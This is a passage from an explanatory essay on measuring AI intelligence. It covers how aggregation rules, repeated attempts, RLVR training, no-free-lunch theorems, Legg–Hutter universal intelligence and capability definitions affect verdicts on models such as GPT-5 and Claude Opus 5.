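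This choice makes a large difference to a well-known attempt to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. It scores models on ten broad abilities, each worth 10%, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities based on more than a century of test results. GPT-4 scored 27% overall. GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories.

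Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that an average lets strengths make up for a complete absence of some essential ability. Fourati recalculated the scores with power means, starting from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the published figure:

| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
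| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Averaged over p from −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% |

The 16% depends heavily on how zeros are handled. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1%, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39%. Raising its memory storage score from 0 to 30% would add only 3 points to the average but would lift the geometric mean to about 55%. The ability scores are also averages. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning drops to 19% if a weighted geometric mean combines its parts, because one of them is zero.

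Fourati prefers the figures in the bottom row, partly because 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%. The comparison is weak support, because a test score depends on how hard the test is, and there is no reason for it to match a percentage of human abilities. Fourati also accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

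People also disagree about the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory gets 9 points toward AGI for its speed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but gives half the weight to a single sensory and motor domain and splits the rest among four kinds of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills. A chatbot with no body could reach 100% on their scale but at most 50% on the one in *Taming the Centaur(s)*, unless it earned sensory credit.

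### Comparisons that every rule settles

Some comparisons don't depend on how the scores are combined. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every input and better on some. A and B would both dominate a model C that scored 0.60 on proofs and 0.45 on puzzles. Raising a score on one input never lowers the maximum, the minimum, a quantile, a weighted mean or a power mean. So none of these can rank C above A or B, whatever the weights, though they can produce a tie if the inputs that separate two models carry no weight.

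If A does worse than B on even one input, a weighted mean that puts all its weight on that input ranks B higher. All weighted means therefore agree only when one model dominates the other or the two have identical scores. This gives a partial ordering, in which A and B can both rank above C without either ranking above the other, so we can sometimes tell from outputs that one model is better than another even if they don't determine how intelligent either one is.

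GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, with higher scores on seven and ties on three. This is why GPT-4 never comes out ahead in Fourati's table. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. Claude Opus 5 beat its predecessor Opus 4.6 in all five areas of business, by 12 points in retail and 57 in car insurance. But neither Opus 5 nor GPT-5.4 dominates the other, as with A and B. Opus 5 led in four areas, while GPT-5.4 completed 68% of the booking attempts and Opus 5 completed 50%.

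These comparisons use averages over groups of inputs. They hold for any weighting of retail against insurance, but a different mix of tasks within retail could change them, and Opus 4.6 may well complete a few tasks that Opus 5 fails. It is probably very rare for one model to dominate another on every input, given how much a new preamble can change a model's answers.

### Many attempts at one question

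The same choice appears within a single input. S(x) is an average over the outputs that the model might produce, but a user who can ask several times may care about something else. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(success in all k attempts) = pᵏ

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k and gives formulas for estimating both from n trials with c successes. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), and the estimate of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For example, five successes in ten trials give about 92% for at least one success in three attempts and 8% for three out of three.

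With equal weights, models A and B are nearly tied on a single attempt. If we require ten successes out of ten, A averages 45% and B 7%, because A is very reliable on proofs and B isn't that reliable on any task. If one success in ten is enough, both average above 99.9%. These figures assume that A has a 50% chance of solving each puzzle on every attempt. If A always solves half the puzzles and never solves the rest, it scores 50% on puzzles under either rule, however many attempts it gets. A's single-attempt average of 0.50 on puzzles is consistent with both cases.

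Real models differ in just this way. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times:

| Model | Average success | Completed at least once | Completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 tasks | 241 tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 tasks | 231 tasks |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 tasks | 68 tasks |

The average scores of Astra and Kimi-K3 are within a point of each other, but Astra completed most tasks either every time or never, while Kimi-K3 completed nearly all of them at least once and few consistently. Some of the inconsistency comes from the test, because another model played the customer and worded its replies differently each time. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar gap for coding agents, whose scores fall by a factor of two to three when they have to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

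A company that processes refunds needs consistency because it can't easily take back the wrong ones, while a mathematician who can reliably check proofs needs only one success. The Jacobian counterexample would be just as valuable if it had taken a thousand attempts.

### Whether training adds ability or only consistency

The number of attempts is central to a dispute about how developers train models to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before RLVR, called base models, with the same models after it, on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook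 them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The trained model then has an average success rate of 45% on a single attempt, compared with 5% for the base model. If each model gets 100 attempts at each problem and only the best answer counts, the base model's average is 99.4% and the trained model's is 50%.

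Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, and doesn't give it new ways of reasoning. They acknowledged that the measure becomes meaningless with enough attempts, since even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. But their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, far too few for random tokens to do so.

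A more realistic worry is that a model reaches the right final answer by luck. Answers in the American mathematics contest AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues manually checked the solutions to some of the hardest problems, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 hard grade-school problems that the base model got right at least once. They found the same pattern in code, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

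In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. It showed no improvement on the science and mathematics set, perhaps because it was trained only on mathematics with whole-number answers. A fairly small language model graded the reasoning, with some checks by hand, so these results depend on how accurately it did so.

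Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that scores at large k fall but dispute what this means. Late in one training run, success on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but the total fell because it lost more problems than it gained. Some of these gains may be smaller than they look, because the base model might already have been able to solve those problems very occasionally. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

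Researchers still disagree about whether training of this kind can extend what a model can do. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, in its ordinary form, it can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to the lack of any signal from problems the model never solves, and argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome it. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the middle position that training sharpens what a model can already do and may unlock new behavior near the edge of its competence.

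The chance of at least one success in k attempts rises with p, the chance of success on each attempt. If training never lowered p on any problem, the trained model could not fall behind the base model at any k. So if the base model really does overtake it, training must have lowered p on some problems. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves a more general result that limits how many times the two models' curves can cross. Liu also shows that if each solution strategy is the only one that works on some problems, any gain in single-attempt success makes at least one problem less likely to be solved.

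That assumption may not hold for real models, and even where it does, the curves need not cross. Chen and colleagues trained a model with a method that focuses on problems it hasn't yet solved. On two difficult sets of problems, the trained model was ahead of its base model on average across the whole range of k they tested. With standard training, the curves do cross, so neither model is better at every k. Someone who will read only one answer should prefer the trained model, while someone who can check hundreds of attempts has a reason to prefer the base model.

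## Averaging over every possible task

The weighted means in the example of models A and B all depended on how much someone decided proofs and puzzles should count. An obvious remedy is to average over every possible task and count each one equally. Nobody could then complain that the selection of tasks favored one of the models.

### Equal weight for every input

For a language model, this average exists. The input domain is finite, so a tester could in principle add up S(x) over all inputs and divide by the number of inputs. Unfortunately, almost all of the inputs are gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, suppose that about 100 of them would make sense as the next token at any point in a text. The share of ten-token inputs that make sense is then

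(100 / 50,000)¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁷

and every further token makes the share 500 times smaller. The guess of 100 hardly matters. With 5,000 sensible tokens at each point, the share would still be only one in ten billion for ten tokens, and far smaller for a page of text. Longer inputs also vastly outnumber shorter ones, so nearly all of the weight falls on inputs of the maximum length.

An equal-weight average would therefore measure how a model responds to random tokens. Suppose the right response is to point out that the message makes no sense. A one-line program that gives this reply to everything would score almost exactly 1 and beat any language model that occasionally tried to interpret a garbled message.

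If inputs could be any length, they couldn't all be weighted equally. The weights must add up to 1, but infinitely many equal weights add up to infinity if they are positive and to zero if they are zero. We could instead average over the first n strings on a list and let n grow, but the result can depend on the order of the list. For example, half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are even if we put two odd numbers before each even one (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …), even though both lists contain every number.

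### The no-free-lunch theorem

Another way to include everything is to consider every possible problem a learner might face. David Wolpert began proving what are now called the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. His summary in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) is that if every possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases they haven't seen.

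For example, suppose there are three inputs, each with a true label of yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 possible labellings. A predictor is given the true labels of the first two inputs and predicts the third. If the first two labels are yes and no, the full labelling must be either yes-no-yes or yes-no-no, and any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of the other three possible pairs, so every predictor is right for four of the eight labellings, whether it continues a pattern, reverses it or ignores the first two labels.

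The proof works the same way for any number of inputs. Scientists often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data held back from it and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the one that does worst. A strange consequence of the proof is that, over all possible problems, this scientist beats one who keeps the best as often as they lose.

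The theorem, which people often cite as proof that no system can be generally intelligent, supports the argument about pretrained models less than they suggest. As in the example, it averages over different possible right answers to the same inputs. Tests of a pretrained model vary the inputs instead, and each input has a fixed right answer, such as whether 9.9 is bigger than 9.11. If we fix the right answers in the example as yes, yes, yes, a predictor that always guesses yes is always right, and one that always guesses no is always wrong. Two models can therefore have different equal-weight averages over inputs, as A and B did, though barely.

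The theorem applies to a model's answers only if its score is averaged over all possible answer keys. Half of the possible keys for a yes-or-no question count "yes" as correct, so every model that answers yes or no would average exactly one half. That average is well defined, but it is the same for GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra.

A pretrained model does resemble the theorem's learner when its prompt contains examples. Sabeti's preamble showed GPT-3 examples of questions to answer and questions to dismiss, and GPT-3 had to work out how to treat the next one. Its fixed weights were in effect a rule for turning examples into guesses, like the predictor's. GPT-3 would have done no better than chance if its results were averaged over every way Sabeti could have sorted the remaining questions. It did much better in practice because Sabeti drew a distinction that people commonly draw, and GPT-3 had learned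 from text written by people.

Wolpert doesn't recommend treating all problems as equally likely either. The equal weighting is a tool for proving results about other weightings, and the more basic result is that performance depends on how well an algorithm matches the problems it actually meets. For average performance, this comes to

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on f), summed over all problems f

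where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. This is a weighted mean again, with problems in place of inputs.

### When the theorem fails

The theorem also has a version for search, in which an algorithm tries one point after another to find the highest or lowest value of a function. Call one function a shuffle of another if it has the same values attached to different points. Igel and Toussaint showed in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search algorithms that never try a point twice perform equally if, and only if, every function is exactly as likely as each of its shuffles.

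Real problems rarely meet this condition. On a map of a real landscape, neighboring points usually have similar heights. If we shuffle the heights at random among the points, the map fills with cliffs and spikes, and the theorem requires this shuffled map to be as likely as the original. Igel and Toussaint prove that even a mild limit on how steeply values can change between neighbors violates the condition.

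They also count how many sets of equally likely functions meet the condition, which requires a set to contain every shuffle of each of its members. For functions that assign yes or no to three points, their formula gives 15 sets out of 255, or about 6%. For four points it gives 31 out of 65,535, or 0.05%, and the share soon becomes negligible as points are added. The count is weaker evidence than the point about neighbors, because the problems people face are not a random set.

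The exact condition for a tie is different for prediction than for search. If all three labels are certain to be yes, all search algorithms tie because every point has the same value. But a predictor that guesses yes still beats one that guesses no.

Showing that the condition fails doesn't tell us which algorithm is better. Igel and Toussaint describe the result as the possibility of a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch. Wolpert makes a similar point and adds a second theorem, which averages over all possible probabilities P(f). If one algorithm does better than another for some choices of P(f), it does correspondingly worse for the rest. So weighting every P(f) equally doesn't identify a better algorithm, just as weighting every problem equally doesn't.

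Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call the assumption of equal likelihood absurd for any real situation. If every raven anyone has seen was black, few people would think the next one is equally likely to be black, white or red. Rathmanner and Hutter would start instead from a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor. They acknowledge David Hume's objection that it is circular to trust inductive reasoning because it has worked so far. But a learner has to assume something, and their assumption is at least very general.

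### Weighting tasks by simplicity

The best-known attempt at a neutral measure of intelligence builds Occam's razor into the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out to measure an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, which can be any rule that gives the probability of each action in light of everything that has happened so far. A language model qualifies, with tokens as its actions.
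- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward. A game of chess with a reward for winning is an environment, and so is an exam.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program runs on a chosen general-purpose computer, called the reference machine.
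- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves the weight.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simple ones more weight because people already score higher on intelligence tests by preferring simple patterns. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. When simple environments carry more weight, an agent that predicts the simpler pattern does better on average.

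Limiting the sum to a finite set of environments would make equal weights possible, but the scores might still not distinguish between agents. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) considers environments that have a fixed number of internal states and never repeat one. If all of these environments have equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The proof resembles the three-input example. For any action in any state, each environment that gives a reward of 1 can be paired with an otherwise identical one that gives 0.

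With Legg and Hutter's weights, agents do get different scores. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it is useless in almost every environment except chess. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward scores higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent, scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weights them as the formula does, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter defend Υ as a definition that practical tests can approximate.

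One objection is that easy tasks dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) contends that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine an agent's score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cutoff depends on the reference machine, but Hibbard notes that some finite list of environments always decides all but a tiny part of the score. He also questions using Occam's razor to weight environments. A scientist has reason to prefer short programs as answers, but the programs in this formula are the problems to be solved, and longer ones tend to be harder. Hibbard concedes that the weights must eventually shrink as complexity grows, because their infinite sum has to be finite.

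### What the reference machine decides

The more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine. A task that takes 20 bits to describe in one programming language may take 200 in another. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them, so it changes each weight by at most a fixed factor. If the translator is 100 bits long, that factor can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter regarded the bound as some protection, but acknowledged that a different machine could change which of two agents ranks higher.

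Hibbard showed that a reference machine can be built to give almost all the weight to any one environment, such as chess. On such a machine, the one-bit program "1" describes chess, and programs for everything else begin with at least eleven zeros. Chess then has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. Deep Blue scores about 0.5, close to the highest possible score, while an agent that is brilliant at everything except chess, where it earns nothing, scores less than 0.001.

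Hutter himself later helped to prove even stronger results. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, used a slightly different version of the measure, in which later rewards can count for less. They showed that the right reference machine puts AIXI near the bottom. AIXI has to take some first action, which we can call a. Consider an environment that gives no reward, ever, to an agent whose first action is a, and full reward forever to an agent that starts in any other way. A short program can describe this environment, so it belongs in the sum. If we choose a reference machine that gives it 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. (AIXI here is still using the original machine to choose its actions. It would be the best agent if it used the same machine as the test.)

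Leike and Hutter also showed that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives that agent nearly the highest possible score. That machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does exactly what the favored agent would do, and gives no reward after the first departure. The favored agent can be one that does nothing, any pretrained language model, or a program that prints "cat" forever. They conclude that this kind of intelligence score is entirely subjective.

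Finally, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, so even dominance, which doesn't depend on weights, can't rank agents. If A does better than B in some environment, they must act differently after some shared history. Another environment can reproduce that history, then give full reward forever if the agent takes B's next action and none otherwise, so B does better there even if its action was foolish.

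Including every possible environment makes models harder to compare, because some environments reward wrong answers. For example, GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but it would no longer do so if the test added environments that penalize correct arithmetic.

### Looking for a natural machine

These constructions are contrived, and a defender of the measure can reply that we should use a natural reference machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's complexity. They expected that switching between simple machines would have little effect on the ranking of highly intelligent agents.

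Nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined a process that moves from machine to machine and is more likely to make a move when the translator is short. If the process settled down, the machines it visited most would be the natural ones, but Müller found that it never does. Another idea is to allow only machines that have short translators to and from some standard machine. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the rule may not exclude the worst cases. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine that favors a chosen agent can imitate an ordinary one with a very short translator, typically about 10 bits. The translator in the other direction gets longer as the favored agent gets more complicated, so the rule offers the least protection against machines that favor a very simple agent, such as one that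 does nothing.

Hibbard proposed basing the measure on an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because we describe the physical world largely in numbers. This is sensible, but it abandons neutrality by choosing one machine because its simple programs resemble the world we live in.

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried the idea in practice. They used BF, a minimal programming language with eight commands, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. Their software generated random programs, discarded those that ran too long or did nothing useful, and let each agent interact with the rest. Random generation produces short programs more often, so the software didn't need to calculate weights. An agent's score was its average reward on a scale from −100 to 100. The software reversed the rewards in half the trials so that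 an agent acting at random would score zero.

With 100,000 steps per trial, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning algorithm in order of sophistication, and an approximation of AIXI. The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the order in which the programs output rewards and observations.

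This is decent evidence that a simple machine chosen in good faith doesn't produce absurd results. But they tried only one reference machine, and acknowledged that it was a single data point. The agents were also easy to rank, since most of them were refinements of simpler ones. Two agents with different strengths, like A and B, are harder to rank, and the experiment gives a hint of what happens in that case. The approximation of AIXI learned slowly, and it lost its lead when the trials were shorter. So even with the machine fixed, the ranking depended on how long the experimenters chose to let the agents learn.

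### Does a small change in the tasks matter?

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) concludes from such difficulties that claims that a system is generally intelligent are undefined, rather than false, unless they specify a distribution of tasks. The paper defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness, all stated relative to a set of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a scoring method and a resource budget. To meet the breadth condition, a system must reach a threshold score on tasks that carry at least 1 − δ of the distribution's weight, where δ is the allowed failure rate.

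The proof that AGI is relative is short. If a system does one task well and another badly, the thresholds can be set between its two scores. The system then qualifies as AGI when all the weight is on the first task, but not when all the weight is on the second. This is correct but not very surprising, since the definition already includes a distribution. A system that reached the threshold on every task would meet the breadth condition under every distribution. The theorem therefore depends on real systems doing badly on some tasks, which was already a premise of the argument about pretrained models.

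Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest possible average, across all distributions over tasks, is its lowest score on any single task. So a guarantee that holds for all weights again requires judging the system by its worst answer.

A second theorem is more interesting, because it would make even a relative verdict nearly worthless. Majumdar describes it as showing that "arbitrarily small perturbations of the task distribution" can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. That conflicts with a basic fact about averages. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and we move a share η of the total weight from some tasks to others. No score on the new tasks can differ from a score on the old ones by more than 1, so

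|new average − old average| ≤ η

Moving 1% of the weight changes the average by at most one percentage point. The same limit applies to the share of tasks a system fails. If the allowed failure rate is 5% and a system fails 1% of tasks by weight, it still qualifies after any shift of up to 4% of the weight.

The theorem's proof is consistent with this, because it only covers shifts larger than the allowed failure rate, δ. The proof moves a share η of the weight onto a task that the system fails, which breaks the breadth condition when η is greater than δ. If δ is 5%, the shift has to be more than 5%, which isn't arbitrarily small. A tiny shift can change the verdict only if the system was already very close to the limit, as with any pass mark.

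A related theorem about robustness contains an error. Its condition allows a system to do noticeably worse on a small share of tasks, δ, after slight changes to them. Majumdar claims that the condition fails if performance drops on any tasks with positive weight, but the proof relies on 1 being no greater than 1 − δ, which is false unless δ is zero. If δ is 5% and performance drops on 1% of tasks, the system still meets the condition.

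Majumdar's third main claim is that no program can decide, from an agent's code, whether the agent is an AGI. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which limits what a program can determine about the behavior of other programs. The claim has little bearing on a pretrained model with a finite input domain and a limit on the length of its answers, because a tester with an enormous amount of time could run the model on every input.

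Averages are therefore fairly stable. If a fraction η of the weight moves between tasks, the difference between two models' averages changes by at most 2η, so a lead of ten percentage points survives any shift of less than 5% of the weight. Reversing a large lead requires a large shift, and large shifts do happen. GPT-3's hypothetical score for sorting questions roughly halved, but only because nonsense went from 1% of the questions to half. Two people who roughly agree on which tasks matter will usually roughly agree on how good a model is, but people who disagree a lot about which tasks to count may not.

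### LeCun, Hassabis and "general" intelligence

Two prominent AI researchers have argued in public about whether general intelligence makes sense as a concept. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports remarks on a podcast by LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta. He said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough of the possible moves in memory.

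Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialize to some extent in the tasks it is learning. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately systems of this kind. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all.

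LeCun then co-wrote a paper with researchers from Columbia University, New York University and the startup Distyl. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they argue that definitions of AGI either demand true generality, which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out, or cover only what humans can do, which isn't general. In response to Hassabis, they argue that even under ideal conditions the human brain can handle only "an infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't see their blind spots.

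The fraction is probably infinitesimal, but only if we count every possible problem equally. Nearly all possible problems are like the shuffled landscape, with no pattern to find, so failing at them is hardly a blind spot. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a system that beats the others on average when all problems count equally, but it doesn't rule out one that does well on every problem people have reason to care about.

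Hassabis's position has a different weakness. Even a very simple program can compute anything, given unlimited time and memory. An interpreter for BF, a programming language with only eight commands, can do so, and nobody would call it intelligent. Hassabis's claim is about learning, which is more demanding than computing, but it still concerns what a system could learn to do with unlimited resources. It therefore tells us little about how good a pretrained model is while its weights stay fixed.

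The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that any finite system, human or machine, has to specialize. Hassabis uses "general" for a very wide range of abilities, while LeCun reserves it for an unlimited range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who consider any weighting of all goals and environments arbitrary, could accept both uses.

LeCun and his coauthors would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans "at anything important that we can do" and can also gain skills that humans lack. They would judge progress by how quickly and reliably a system learns new skills rather than by a checklist. But a tester still has to choose which new skills to try, and people have to decide which ones count as "important".

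## What an answer shows about the ability behind it

Averages, best cases and universal measures are all based on the quality of a model's outputs. Many people would object that intelligence is a capability, meaning what the model can do under suitable conditions, and that its performance on a given input is only imperfect evidence of that capability. A student who fails an algebra exam because of a fever can still do algebra, and a model that gives a foolish answer may be able to give a good one.

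This reply removes some of the unevenness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on the bare car wash question and 85% with a prompt that made it set out the situation first. The two scores conflict as measures of performance, but both are consistent with the model being able to solve the puzzle usually when given the right prompt. Differences between tasks remain. If a simple prompt gets a model to prove theorems but no prompt gets it to read clocks, a single verdict still needs a rule for combining the two results. The reply can give each task a steadier score, but only if testers can work out what a model can do from what it does.

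### Successes, failures and luck

The writer Gwern Branwen, who published many experiments with GPT-3 in 2020, proposed the rule that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A failed prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because another prompt might work. The same logic applies to any claim that something exists, since one example proves it but a search that finds none may have missed one.

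Unlike a black swan, a right answer can be a fluke. Suppose that a model has no idea what six plus eight is and picks a whole number from 1 to 20 at random. It has a 40% chance of producing 14 at least once in ten tries. How much a success proves depends on a ratio:

strength of evidence = P(success if the model has the ability) / P(success if it is guessing)

For one answer to a yes-or-no question, the ratio can't exceed 2. For a correct proof several pages long, it is enormous.

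Some researchers try to exclude flukes by setting a minimum success rate. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's reach if the model solves it in more than about 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) adds a higher threshold for reliable capability. A low threshold makes sense for long mathematical solutions, but flipping a coin would pass it on any yes-or-no question, so the threshold has to depend on how easy the answer is to guess.

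A single failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some causes unrelated to ability, including ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer, and defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that can no longer do a task from one that still does it on some attempts. Its worked example allows four attempts per task. That is too few to tell the two apart with much confidence, because a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts will fail all four 41% of the time.

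The second half of Gwern's rule creates a different problem, because if failures never count against an ability, anyone can credit a model with any ability and dismiss every failure by saying that a better prompt exists. For example, someone could claim that GPT-3 was able to design a working fusion reactor. This might be true in a useless sense, since a prompt could contain the complete design and an instruction to copy it.

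Each failure makes it somewhat less likely that a model has an ability. A model with no success in 128 attempts could still have a success rate of about 2.3%, since a model with that rate would fail all 128 about 5% of the time, but a much higher rate is very unlikely. Similarly, if skilled people search for a month and find no prompt that works, the model is less likely to have the ability, even though nobody can try every prompt.

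It also helps to state the claim so that it could turn out false. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests the form

f|A ≈ g

which means that model f behaves like the ideal function g on a stated set of inputs A. "GPT-3 can tell sense from nonsense" is hard to refute. "With this preamble, GPT-3 sorts at least 90% of questions of this kind correctly" is easy to test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, list other conditions that a tester should report, such as the version of the model, the temperature, any tools it could use and the limit on tokens or queries.

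### What it means for a program to try

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, a 2024 paper by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, defines capability in a way that deals with luck and with answers hidden in the prompt. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Philosophers have analyzed human abilities this way since the early twentieth century. On this view, a sleeping pianist can play the piano because she would play it if she tried.

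A program may have no intentions, so Harding and Sharadin give "trying" a thinner meaning. A model tries to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They offer a test with two conditions:

- If someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, the output changes.
- If someone changes the input in a way that doesn't matter to the task, the output stays the same.

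For example, a model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and the same answer when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, the model still answers the original question correctly, but it also outputs 57 after the tester changes 23 to 24. Its correct answer is no evidence that it can add, because it is following the instruction.

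The test applies to less artificial cases too. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, which did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple tricks, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words, and it did worse on examples designed so that those tricks would fail. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of questions about cause and effect. Both models succeeded reliably, so repeating the original tests would not have revealed the tricks or the memorization.

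To evaluate a model on this account, a tester tries several prompts and settings, discards the outputs where the model wasn't trying to do the task, and checks whether it reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set of conditions. The account also explains why prompts matter. Examples in a prompt can get a model to try the intended task, and an instruction to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. The examples of nonsense in Cammarata's preamble got GPT-3 to attempt a task that Lacker's prompt had not set.

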